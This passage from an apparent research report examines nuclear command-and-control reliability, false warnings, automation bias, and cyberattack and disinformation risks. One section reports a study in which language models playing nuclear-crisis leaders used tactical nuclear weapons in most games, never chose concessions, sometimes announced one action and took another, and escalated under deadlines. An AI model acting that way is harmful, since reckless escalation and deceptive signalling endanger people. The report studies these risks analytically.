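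A long record of success can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini report that American telephone switches, which ran complex software, had met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. Then, on 15 January 1990, the network had a large outage.

### Whether nuclear command meets the conditions

Growth is most likely to make a system less safe when one failure can disable the whole system, when the same cause can disable both a component and its backup, when people have little time to correct an error, and when real use is too rare to learn from. NC3 meets some of these conditions much more clearly than others.

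Redundancy works best against failures to deliver an order. According to Hayes, the American NC3 system has more than 200 separate systems, with no single operating system or programming language. They include parallel communications channels that can do the same job without depending closely on each other. One broken radio should not stop an order, and a fault in one program may not exist in another. General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2019 that he had never lost contact with them in 27 months. But he said he could not effectively explain why the system worked so well, because it had been built about 50 years earlier through many different pathways.

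By the rule of three, 27 months without a failure shows only that the chance of losing contact in a given month is probably below 3/27, or 11 per cent. Earlier commanders' experience would lower that figure, but all of it comes from peacetime. The rules that Hayes studied rate 99 per cent connectivity on certain airborne links to missile sites as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. Testers can check targets like these with a few hundred trials, but checking a 1 in 10,000 failure rate for the whole sequence from order to launch would take about 30,000. The Air Force simulates Minuteman launches twice a year, so if each exercise counted as one trial, that would take 15,000 years.

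Communications systems would also behave differently in war than in tests. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who argued that the chance of getting a message through would vary from moment to moment during a nuclear attack. Explosions would disturb radio signals, aircraft would move in and out of range, and generators would run out of fuel. Many links could fail for the same reason, so multiplying their peacetime failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that all of them fail. Operators would try to improvise, but the safeguards against unauthorised launch would make that difficult.

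Growth does the most harm to the "never" half of the always/never requirement. Suppose that any one of n channels can deliver a launch order. A real order fails to arrive only if all n channels fail, so each extra channel makes delivery more reliable. But a false order gets through if even one channel accepts it. If each channel independently has a chance f of accepting a false order, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − (1 − f)^n, which rises with every added channel. Requiring two channels to agree would reduce this danger, but it would also make a real order easier to block. Strong authentication is a better solution because it lowers f on every channel, although a flaw in shared authentication code could affect them all.

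False warnings follow the same pattern if any sensor can start an alert. The danger is smaller when people have time to compare sensors, as they did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Schneider quotes the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who thought that the "tight coupling of sensors, assessment centers, and response systems" made it harder to respond well to a warning. The tightness of this coupling depends on policy as well as machinery. With the same sensors, leaders have much more time if their government plans to wait for an attack to land than if it plans to launch on warning. A crisis can quickly tighten the coupling, since forces on higher alert need fewer steps to launch.

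The evidence therefore suggests that growth makes only some kinds of failure more likely. Adding parts to NC3 probably makes it harder to cut leaders off from their forces in peacetime. It also makes false warnings and false orders more likely unless the owners tighten the rules for accepting them, and it makes rare interactions harder to find in advance. Nobody has enough data to say how large these effects are. States with few sensors or communication links have less complexity to manage, but also fewer ways to discover that a warning is false.

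Edelman calls age perhaps the biggest single strain on American NC3, because many systems have stayed in service long past their planned lives. Their replacements should break down less often. But Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers build confidence in a design by changing it in small steps. The United States is replacing satellites, radars and command aircraft in the same period, so test results from the old equipment may be of little use in predicting how reliable the new equipment will be.

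Lindsay recommends using different kinds of systems to avoid shared weaknesses, but adds that this makes them much harder to connect. The current patchwork has that variety partly by accident. Engineers also know less about shared failures in digital controls than in pumps and valves, and Ma and colleagues report that work on estimating them is still under way. If the new systems run the same software at many sites, operators will find them easier to understand and maintain, but a single fault could disable more of them at once.

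## How AI systems change the risk of failure

The computers at NORAD and the program that CrowdStrike updated followed rules that programmers had written. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples and the program adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the rule that the program then follows, and often nobody can say exactly what it is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists nuclear command and control among the areas where armed forces are developing or fielding AI.

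### Learned behaviour and missing examples

Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a definite cause, as CrowdStrike's investigators did, and correct it. They can rarely find such a definite cause in a trained program. They can add examples of the case that went wrong and train the program again, but this may also change its answers in cases it used to get right.

Errors are especially likely when an input differs from the training examples. If engineers in 1983 had trained a program on simulated missile exhausts against a dark sky, sunlight on high clouds would have been new to it, but it would still have produced an answer, perhaps with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, cited in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), found that image-recognition programs could, with high confidence, label pictures that people could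 not recognise as anything.

Horowitz points out that a program for detecting nuclear attacks would have to train on simulations, because there are almost no real attacks to learn from. Sensors have recorded many missile tests and space launches, and a great many uneventful nights, but nobody has a recording of a large attack on a nuclear-armed state that includes jamming and decoys. The simulations must therefore rely on their designers' guesses about how an enemy would attack. The program might miss a real attack that took another form, or mistake a harmless event that resembled the simulations for an attack.

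In 1979, NORAD had a false alarm because data from a simulated attack reached its live screens. A program trained on similar simulations would probably have classified that data as a real attack with high confidence.

Testing on more simulations cannot solve this problem, because even a million simulated attacks without an error provide little evidence of how a system would handle a real attack that differs from them.

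### Shared models and fast reactions

Training the largest AI models is so expensive that only a few companies do it, and many other organisations build their tools on those models. This creates a new source of common-cause failure. If a model misreads a certain kind of satellite image, every tool built on it may do the same. An intelligence agency, a military headquarters and a foreign ministry could then send a president three reports that seem to confirm each other but repeat a single mistake. Buying models from different companies would help, though perhaps less than expected, because the companies train them on much of the same text and imagery.

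Automated systems can also react to each other faster than people can follow. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

Two rivals' military AI systems could raise each other's alert levels in a loop. Suppose one side's system responds to a rival's alert by recommending that mobile missiles leave their bases, and the rival's system treats that movement as grounds for a higher alert. Six steps would take six hours if officials spent an hour on each, leaving time to telephone the other capital, but only a minute if machines spent ten seconds on each. The faster loop requires either machines with permission to act or officials who approve whatever the machines recommend, so the danger depends on policy as well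 as speed.

Horowitz describes a slower version of this danger that could arise even without AI in the nuclear forces. If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it has time to think about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or give lower-level commanders authority to launch, both of which leave less time to catch a mistake.

### Too much trust and too little

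Keeping a person in charge protects well against these failures only if the person checks the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. An error in an automated aid and a practice of relying on the automatic settings both contributed.

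A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. As a result, officers could miss more false alarms from a missile-warning system that raises fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an old system raises ten false alarms a year and officers fail to catch 1 in 100 of them. One false alarm then gets past them every ten years. If a new system raises only one false alarm a year, but officers trust it so much that they fail to catch 1 in 5, one gets past them every five years, twice as often as with the old system.

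People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology tends to move through three periods. At first, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is common. Disappointment and accidents then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology keeps improving but people rely on it less than they should. With enough experience, their expectations match its performance. The first period is the most dangerous for strategic stability, particularly if enthusiasm leads a military to deploy a system that still has serious safety problems. In the second period, officers might ignore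 a good program that correctly classified a warning as false. Horowitz adds that a little distrust could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

This sequence is a conceptual model, and Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies do not follow it. Missile warning may have particular trouble reaching the third period. Officers can learn from experience how often a program raises false alarms, but not how well it detects a nuclear attack unless one happens.

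### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to test how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden.

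In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right, and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also scored each participant's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience of using it. The table gives their estimates of how often people changed their answers after advice from AI:

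| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. Less skilled participants also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

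These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they may appear, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The estimates for the most knowledgeable people are also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

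Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change them for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while how the source was described made almost no difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

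Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets needed advice less. A missile warning officer's situation may be closer to the civilians', since nobody has practised on real attacks. Neither experiment included the fear or fatigue of a nuclear crisis, and participants faced no penalty for a wrong answer.

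### Which states would take more risks with AI

Horowitz thinks a government's willingness to rely on AI of doubtful reliability depends mainly on how much it trusts its second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept a less reliable system because it is faster, while a state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from the extra speed. Horowitz expects countries such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

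The limited evidence fits this theory. Russia, which Horowitz says sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. When the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he liked "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. Two countries are too few to test the theory, and they differ in other ways. For example, Horowitz suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they do not trust their soldiers to obey a launch order.

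If the argument is right, the riskiest systems will tend to appear in the states where an error would be most dangerous. States with small forces usually have fewer sensors that could show a warning to be false, and governments that fear a first strike are less willing to spend time checking.

### Forecasts and advisers

AI could influence a nuclear decision without being connected to a weapon, by forecasting what a rival will do or advising on a response. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its users gave it mostly information that fitted their existing belief in American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN did not use machine learning, but a modern model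 could fail in the same way, producing a forecast that looks like independent evidence but only reflects its users' assumptions.

Militaries now regularly use AI advisers for conventional targeting. Kahn and colleagues write that an American system called Maven let about 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days. Using so few people also leaves far fewer in a position to notice an error.

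### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models reason about such a crisis by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that replaced the chosen action with a more severe one.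 Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concessionary options, even when losing.

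The most useful result concerns deadlines. Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| Games won by GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |
| Games won by Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% |
| Games in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it very cautious. This is another form of the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because good behaviour under one set of conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour under another. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in behaviour.

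The models' forecasts failed in a similar way. Their predictions were mostly fairly accurate in the games without deadlines, but under a deadline they sometimes identified a danger and still predicted restraint. Just before losing one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it forecast only a threat. In another game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

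The high rate of nuclear use does not show what these models would do in reality. The rules gave territory each turn to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game, so escalation was often a good move. In Schneider's wargame, by contrast, no more than 21 per cent of the human teams in any group used nuclear weapons, but those teams made only one move per scenario and had no such scoring rule. Payne's 21 games are also too few to measure rare behaviour reliably, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

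The games are even weaker evidence of how often an AI adviser would lead to nuclear use. As Payne writes, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A leader can reject an adviser's recommendation, and may ask only for a forecast or a list of options. Payne's experiment involved no human leader, so it did not measure how often one would defer to an AI adviser. The aircraft experiments measured deference, but on a far simpler task.

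Some of the weaknesses could still carry over to advice. If a staff officer mentions that the president must decide within the hour, the model might recommend more aggressive action than it would without the deadline. A model that never chooses concessions might also leave them off its list of options, and a tired leader might not notice that they are missing. Forecasts that are accurate early in a crisis might fail once the rival becomes desperate, and by then officials would have learned to trust them. Payne's results are a reason to test for these failures, but they do not show that the failures are common.

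The games are also relevant to the concern about two automated systems reacting to each other. In Payne's game between two copies of Claude, one side chose a large nuclear campaign on the fifth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the contrast, but testing one model alone would not show how a pair behaves.

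### How AI could make warning safer

One argument for using AI in missile warning is that people get tired, make mistakes and cannot compare data from hundreds of sensors in a few seconds. Horowitz argues that a good program could recognise a launch sooner and so give leaders more time to think. That time is useful even to a leader who already thinks an attack is likely. The program could also filter out false alarms.

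Machine learning may be better suited to filtering out false alarms than to detecting attacks, because there is plenty of real data on the harmless events that cause false alarms. A program trained on decades of data about sunlight, space launches and falling rocket bodies might have identified the cause of the Soviet warning of 1983 within seconds. If such a program is only allowed to raise doubts about a warning, its errors make a missed attack more likely but cannot create a false alarm. A state whose forces would survive a first strike can accept that risk more easily than one that relies on launch on warning. This fits Horowitz's point that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate shapes how it uses AI.

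Horowitz also doubts that militaries would adopt AI as carelessly as some critics fear. Militaries want their weapons to work, test them at length and dislike giving up control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. These are good reasons to expect caution about letting machines launch weapons, but they are less reassuring about automation bias, because an officer who approves everything the machine recommends is still in the loop.

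### Automated retaliation

The most extreme proposal is to let a machine retaliate if a country's leaders are dead. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once switched on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

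Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time to react to an attack. A serious argument for such a system is that a rival has less to gain from killing a country's leaders if retaliation is certain even after their deaths. The leaders also have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because being struck first would no longer remove their ability to respond. If the system reduced the loss from being struck first from 100 to 90, and the loss from striking first stayed at 80, the pre-emption threshold would rise from 0.80 to 0.89.

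But the machine could launch by mistake, or someone could tamper with it. If it halved the annual chance of an attack on the leadership, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a mistaken launch were about as bad as such an attack, the machine would be worth having only if it launched by mistake less than once in 10,000 years. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 years of operation without a failure. Perimeter reduced the danger by leaving the last decision to a person and by waiting for explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar signal. A system that launched automatically on a warning would have neither protection.

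A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. Retaliating against a nuclear power may be irrational once deterrence has failed, but a machine can still carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the scenario, President Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear response. In one version he would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Participants in the first two experiments were members of the British public, and those in the third were 117 British members of parliament (MPs), who read both versions.

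| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults, 2023 | About 1,060 adults, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear use seem more likely if NATO defied the threat | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Made people less willing to defy the threat | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Made accidental nuclear use seem more likely | Yes, by about 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |

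The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to defy Russia but didn't make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates of that risk, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

The experiments probably overstate the advantage of automation, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and its rival might suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. They worry that a leader planning aggression might see a benefit in one, and the MPs' answers give that concern some support. The system in their scenario would be far more dangerous than Perimeter,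 because it would launch a nuclear weapon as soon as its sensors reported a NATO missile or strike aircraft. A single false detection could therefore start a nuclear war.

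## Telling attack, deception and malfunction apart in a crisis

Suppose that the link between an early-warning satellite and a command centre fails. A routine software update may have clashed with older equipment, hackers may have cut the link to hide a missile launch, or an impostor may have sent the ground station a forged maintenance order that led a technician to switch the equipment off. The duty officer could see the same blank screen whether the cause was a malfunction, a classical cyberattack or cyber-cognitive influence. A false missile track is just as ambiguous, because test data that leaks onto a live display can look exactly like data forged by an intruder.

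The officer most urgently needs to know whether a nuclear attack is under way. Finding the cause of the outage would help but might not settle this. Even if hackers cut the link, they might be spies who did so by accident, or combatants in a conventional war who want only to weaken regional missile defences.

### How long investigators need

In 2010, the Air Force lost contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. Security teams needed several hours to inspect all the launch sites. According to Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, analysts had found no sign of malice three days later but were still working on the cause.

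Failures in larger systems take longer to diagnose. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power about 90 seconds after voltages began rising rapidly. The Government of Spain (2025) reported 49 days later that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. More than 75 people had worked on that question, and some of the data they received was incomplete or contradictory. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the final report by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, was published almost 11 months after the event. It attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, which makes it a glitch in the sense used here.

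A single military link should be much easier to investigate than a national grid, but even a few hours would be too long for a government that plans to launch on warning. Acton notes that identifying who carried out a cyber operation becomes more accurate with time, but leaders in a crisis may have to act before the investigation is finished. Rid and Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution depends partly on states' judgement, not on forensic evidence alone. In the first hour, that judgement would rest mostly on what leaders already believed.

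### How much an outage should raise the fear of attack

Suppose the link would go dead on 90 per cent of nights with a nuclear attack and on 1 per cent of other nights. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the outage, then 100,000 such nights would include 100 attacks, 90 of them with an outage. The other 99,900 nights would include 999 harmless outages. Only 90 of the 1,089 outages would come with an attack, so the officer should put the chance of an attack at about 8 per cent.

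If the chance was already 1 in 20, as it might be at the peak of a severe crisis, the same calculation gives about 83 per cent, just above the pre-emption threshold of 80 per cent in the earlier example. The equipment and the blank screen are the same in both cases, and only the leaders' earlier beliefs differ.

All three threats could contribute to the higher figure. Suppose a real crisis has raised leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack to 1 in 100. An outage would then raise it to 48 per cent. But if an influence campaign has planted reports that leaders consider five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not, their estimate before the outage would be close to 1 in 20, and the outage would take it past the threshold. A hacker could then cause the outage at the worst moment. The outage could also happen by chance, since a link that fails on one night in 100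 has about a 12 per cent chance of failing at least once in a crisis of 13 days, the length of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The result also depends on how reliable the link is. *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence* (Cimbala, 2018) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who argued that warning systems make more errors of both kinds in a crisis, missing real attacks and reporting false ones. Forces behave unusually, and people who know the other side's peacetime routine may misread what they see. Suppose that in a crisis the link would fail on 5 per cent of nights without an attack and on only 70 per cent of nights with one. If the starting chance of an attack is 1 in 20, an outage should then raise the estimate to 42 per cent instead of 83. Leaders therefore have a reason to trust their instruments less in a crisis, when they are most afraid.

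### A glitch read as an attack

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska lost contact with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. An official tried to telephone NORAD in Colorado to ask why, but that line was dead too. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a simultaneous breakdown seemed so unlikely that people feared an attack, and SAC ordered its whole alert force to prepare for take-off. SAC called off the alert after an American bomber circling over Thule made contact with the radar station.

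A single AT&T switch in Colorado had cut both connections. The company had wrongly assured the government that the circuits were redundant, so SAC's officers reasoned sensibly but from a false belief about their network.

Recent events can make this kind of mistake more likely. In April 2018, a few days after the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria, Syrian air defences fired several missiles at night and state media reported a new attack. Hours later, a military source said a false alarm had set off the sirens and missiles, DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018) reports. But according to the South China Morning Post, a commander in the alliance supporting the Syrian government blamed the alarm on a "joint electronic attack" on Syrian radar by Israel and the United States. Even after the Syrian military had accepted that no missiles had been fired at Syria,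 people on the same side could disagree about whether an enemy had caused the alarm.

### When a second source helps

Officers who lose one link will usually look at another. How much they learn depends on whether the two links can fail for the same reason. The table continues the example, assuming that an attack would have a separate 90 per cent chance of disabling each link unless the two always fail together:

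| What officers find when they check a second link | Chance of attack, if it started at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of attack, if it started at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| They have not checked yet | 8% | 83% |
| It works, and the links share no causes of failure | 0.9% | 32% |
| It is dead, and the links share no causes of failure | 89% | 99.8% |
| It is dead, and half of the first link's harmless failures also disable it | 14% | 89% |
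| It is dead, and the two links always fail together | 8% | 83% |

In 1961, officers at SAC thought that the two connections could not fail from the same cause, but both depended on the same switch. Using the numbers in the table, they would have put the chance of an attack on a quiet night at 89 per cent instead of the correct 8 per cent. The bomber over Thule was valuable because its radio did not depend on the switch.

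A different kind of sensor can provide a similar check. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the right people. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to order a launch, while Russian satellites monitoring American missile fields detected no launches. This did not rule out a single missile from a submarine, but it made a full-scale attack seem much less likely, and the satellites were not subject to the radar's difficulty in identifying the rocket.

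A crisis can also leave operators without a second source to check a warning against. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Other radars should have covered the same area but were not operating. The facility that normally warned the operators about satellites had taken on other work because of the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

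AI may help officers recognise a faulty sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles. But Agahi warns that AI may lack the political context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Software that combines many sources into one assessment could also hide that several of them depend on the same satellite. The same software might be unable to tell sabotage from wear, since both can produce strange readings.

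### An attack passed off as a glitch

An attacker may want the victim to mistake an attack for a malfunction. Acton points out that a well-designed cyber weapon can make a loss of data look accidental, which gives the attacker time for a surprise follow-up. According to CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, Stuxnet hid the damage it was doing, and Iran took about four years to identify it after an early version had apparently got into Natanz.

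Hackers could also accustom the victim to outages so that it ignores the one that accompanies a real attack. Suppose they shut the link down briefly about once every ten nights for several months. Operators who thought the equipment was failing would come to expect an outage on 10 per cent of ordinary nights instead of 1 per cent. If they put the chance of attack at 1 in 20 during a crisis, another outage would raise that estimate to only 32 per cent.

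This method has drawbacks for the attacker. Each outage gives engineers another chance to find the malicious code, and the owner is likely to repair or replace a link that keeps failing. The attacker would also have to deceive or disable the other sensors. Hiding a cyber operation is therefore much easier than hiding the nuclear attack it is supposed to support.

Uncertainty about sabotage can last for years and affect how a government sees its own weapons. CSIS notes that many people suspect American hacking caused North Korean missile tests to fail, but there is no concrete evidence that it did. If North Korea's leaders do not know either, they may blame hackers for engineering failures and overestimate the United States' ability to disarm them, or blame their engineers for failures that hackers caused and become too confident in their deterrent.

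### A rumour that exploits a real outage

Someone who wants to cause alarm can wait for a real failure and supply a false explanation. Twenty-three minutes after the Spanish and Portuguese blackout began in April 2025, a Portuguese text attributed to CNN appeared, quoting European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as blaming a Russian cyberattack. Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* reports that the quotation was invented and kept spreading in several languages after CNN Portugal and the Commission denied it. A Commission spokeswoman told dpa that some people had reacted as if there had been a deliberate attack.

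Reputable news organisations also spread a false explanation. That afternoon, CNN Portugal, Sky News and the BBC reported within five minutes of each other that a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" had caused the blackout. CNN Portugal cited a Reuters alert, since deleted, that attributed the claim to the Portuguese grid operator, which denies making it. The other two did not make their source clear, so all three may have repeated the same mistake.

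Rumours of an attack are likely after any large outage, so they should have little effect on a leader's estimate of the probability that an attack caused it. Suppose that estimate is 83 per cent, and that a claim of sabotage would appear after 95 per cent of accidental outages and 98 per cent of those caused by an attack. The claim should then raise the estimate by less than one percentage point. But a leader who mistook it for a genuine intelligence report, ten times as likely to appear during an attack as during an accidental outage, would raise the estimate to 98 per cent.

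The blackout is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a nuclear warning link failed. Millions of people noticed that the lights had gone out, whereas a military outage would normally be secret. A forger would have to know about the outage to exploit it quickly, perhaps because the forger had caused it or because the same satellite served civilians. But *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) suggests that because the public knows so little about American nuclear command, disinformation could damage confidence in it during a long crisis. Officials could not easily disprove a rumour without revealing how the system works.

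### A third party that provokes two nuclear powers

Someone outside the crisis may also cause the failure. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, explains that the term "catalytic" comes from chemistry, because the third party starts a reaction between two others and expects to emerge unharmed. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the superpowers. Some American strategists imagined China firing missiles from submarines in the hope that the United States and the Soviet Union would blame each other. Acton calls this scenario absurd, since a nuclear war would have been terrible for China even as a bystander.

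He thinks hacking makes an accidental catalytic war plausible. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American nuclear networks. Suppose that in a crisis with Russia, the United States finds malicious code in one of these networks and considers Russia twice as likely to have planted it as either of the others. The chance that Russia did it is then only one half, but officials may feel they have to assume the worst about Russia.

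In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered hackers in its military networks. According to the White House official Richard Clarke, the government "assumed" that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* describes how the public also tends to blame familiar enemies when the facts are unclear.

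Allowing for third parties should make leaders calmer about an outage. In the example of the dead link, suppose that other countries' hackers would cause an outage on a further 2 per cent of nights without a nuclear attack. An outage would then raise the estimated chance of an attack from 5 per cent to about 61 per cent, rather than 83 per cent. Acton is unsure how strongly a real government would react. Doubt about who was responsible might restrain it, but it might also see the intrusion as preparation for an attack on all its nuclear forces.

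Deliberate provocation is harder to carry out. Futter quotes an international commission that asked whether outsiders, including non-state groups, could trick a warning network into reporting an attack. Johnson thinks this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but that AI will make it easier. The provocateur would also have to choose a time when both rivals already feared an attack, and hope that neither found contrary evidence or convinced the other of its innocence.

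False news needs less skill. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious. The episode shows that a crude fake can provoke a nuclear-armed state's minister into a public threat, but a threat on Twitter is far less serious than an order to launch. Israel and Pakistan were also not in a military crisis with each other, so the story had little existing fear to build on.

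### Why people tend to distrust alarms

People's reactions to alarms have been more encouraging than these cases might suggest. Officers doubted the false warnings of 1979 and 1983, and vulnerable teams in the 580-player wargame were cautious about nuclear use. When the Thule radar mistook the Moon for an attack in 1960, NORAD had reason to doubt the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. That evidence was useful because it came from outside the warning system, so no fault in a radar or computer could have affected it.

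Leaders have also given each other the benefit of the doubt in crises. At the tensest point of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both countries sent up fighters. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber. But the Soviet Union let American fighters escort it home, as Cimbala recounts.

This distrust is usually correct. If the starting chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, 11 out of 12 outages in the example would be harmless. Experience will therefore reinforce officers' habit of assuming that a dead link is a technical fault.

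It is less clear that the habit would survive a severe crisis. In many past alarms, other sensors contradicted the warning, but a dead link may leave no warning for them to contradict. Cimbala quotes Blair's argument that launch on warning ends the decision process too early for repeated estimates "to converge on reality". An officer who could work out that an alarm is false may not have time to do so.

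### Whether disbelief can go too far

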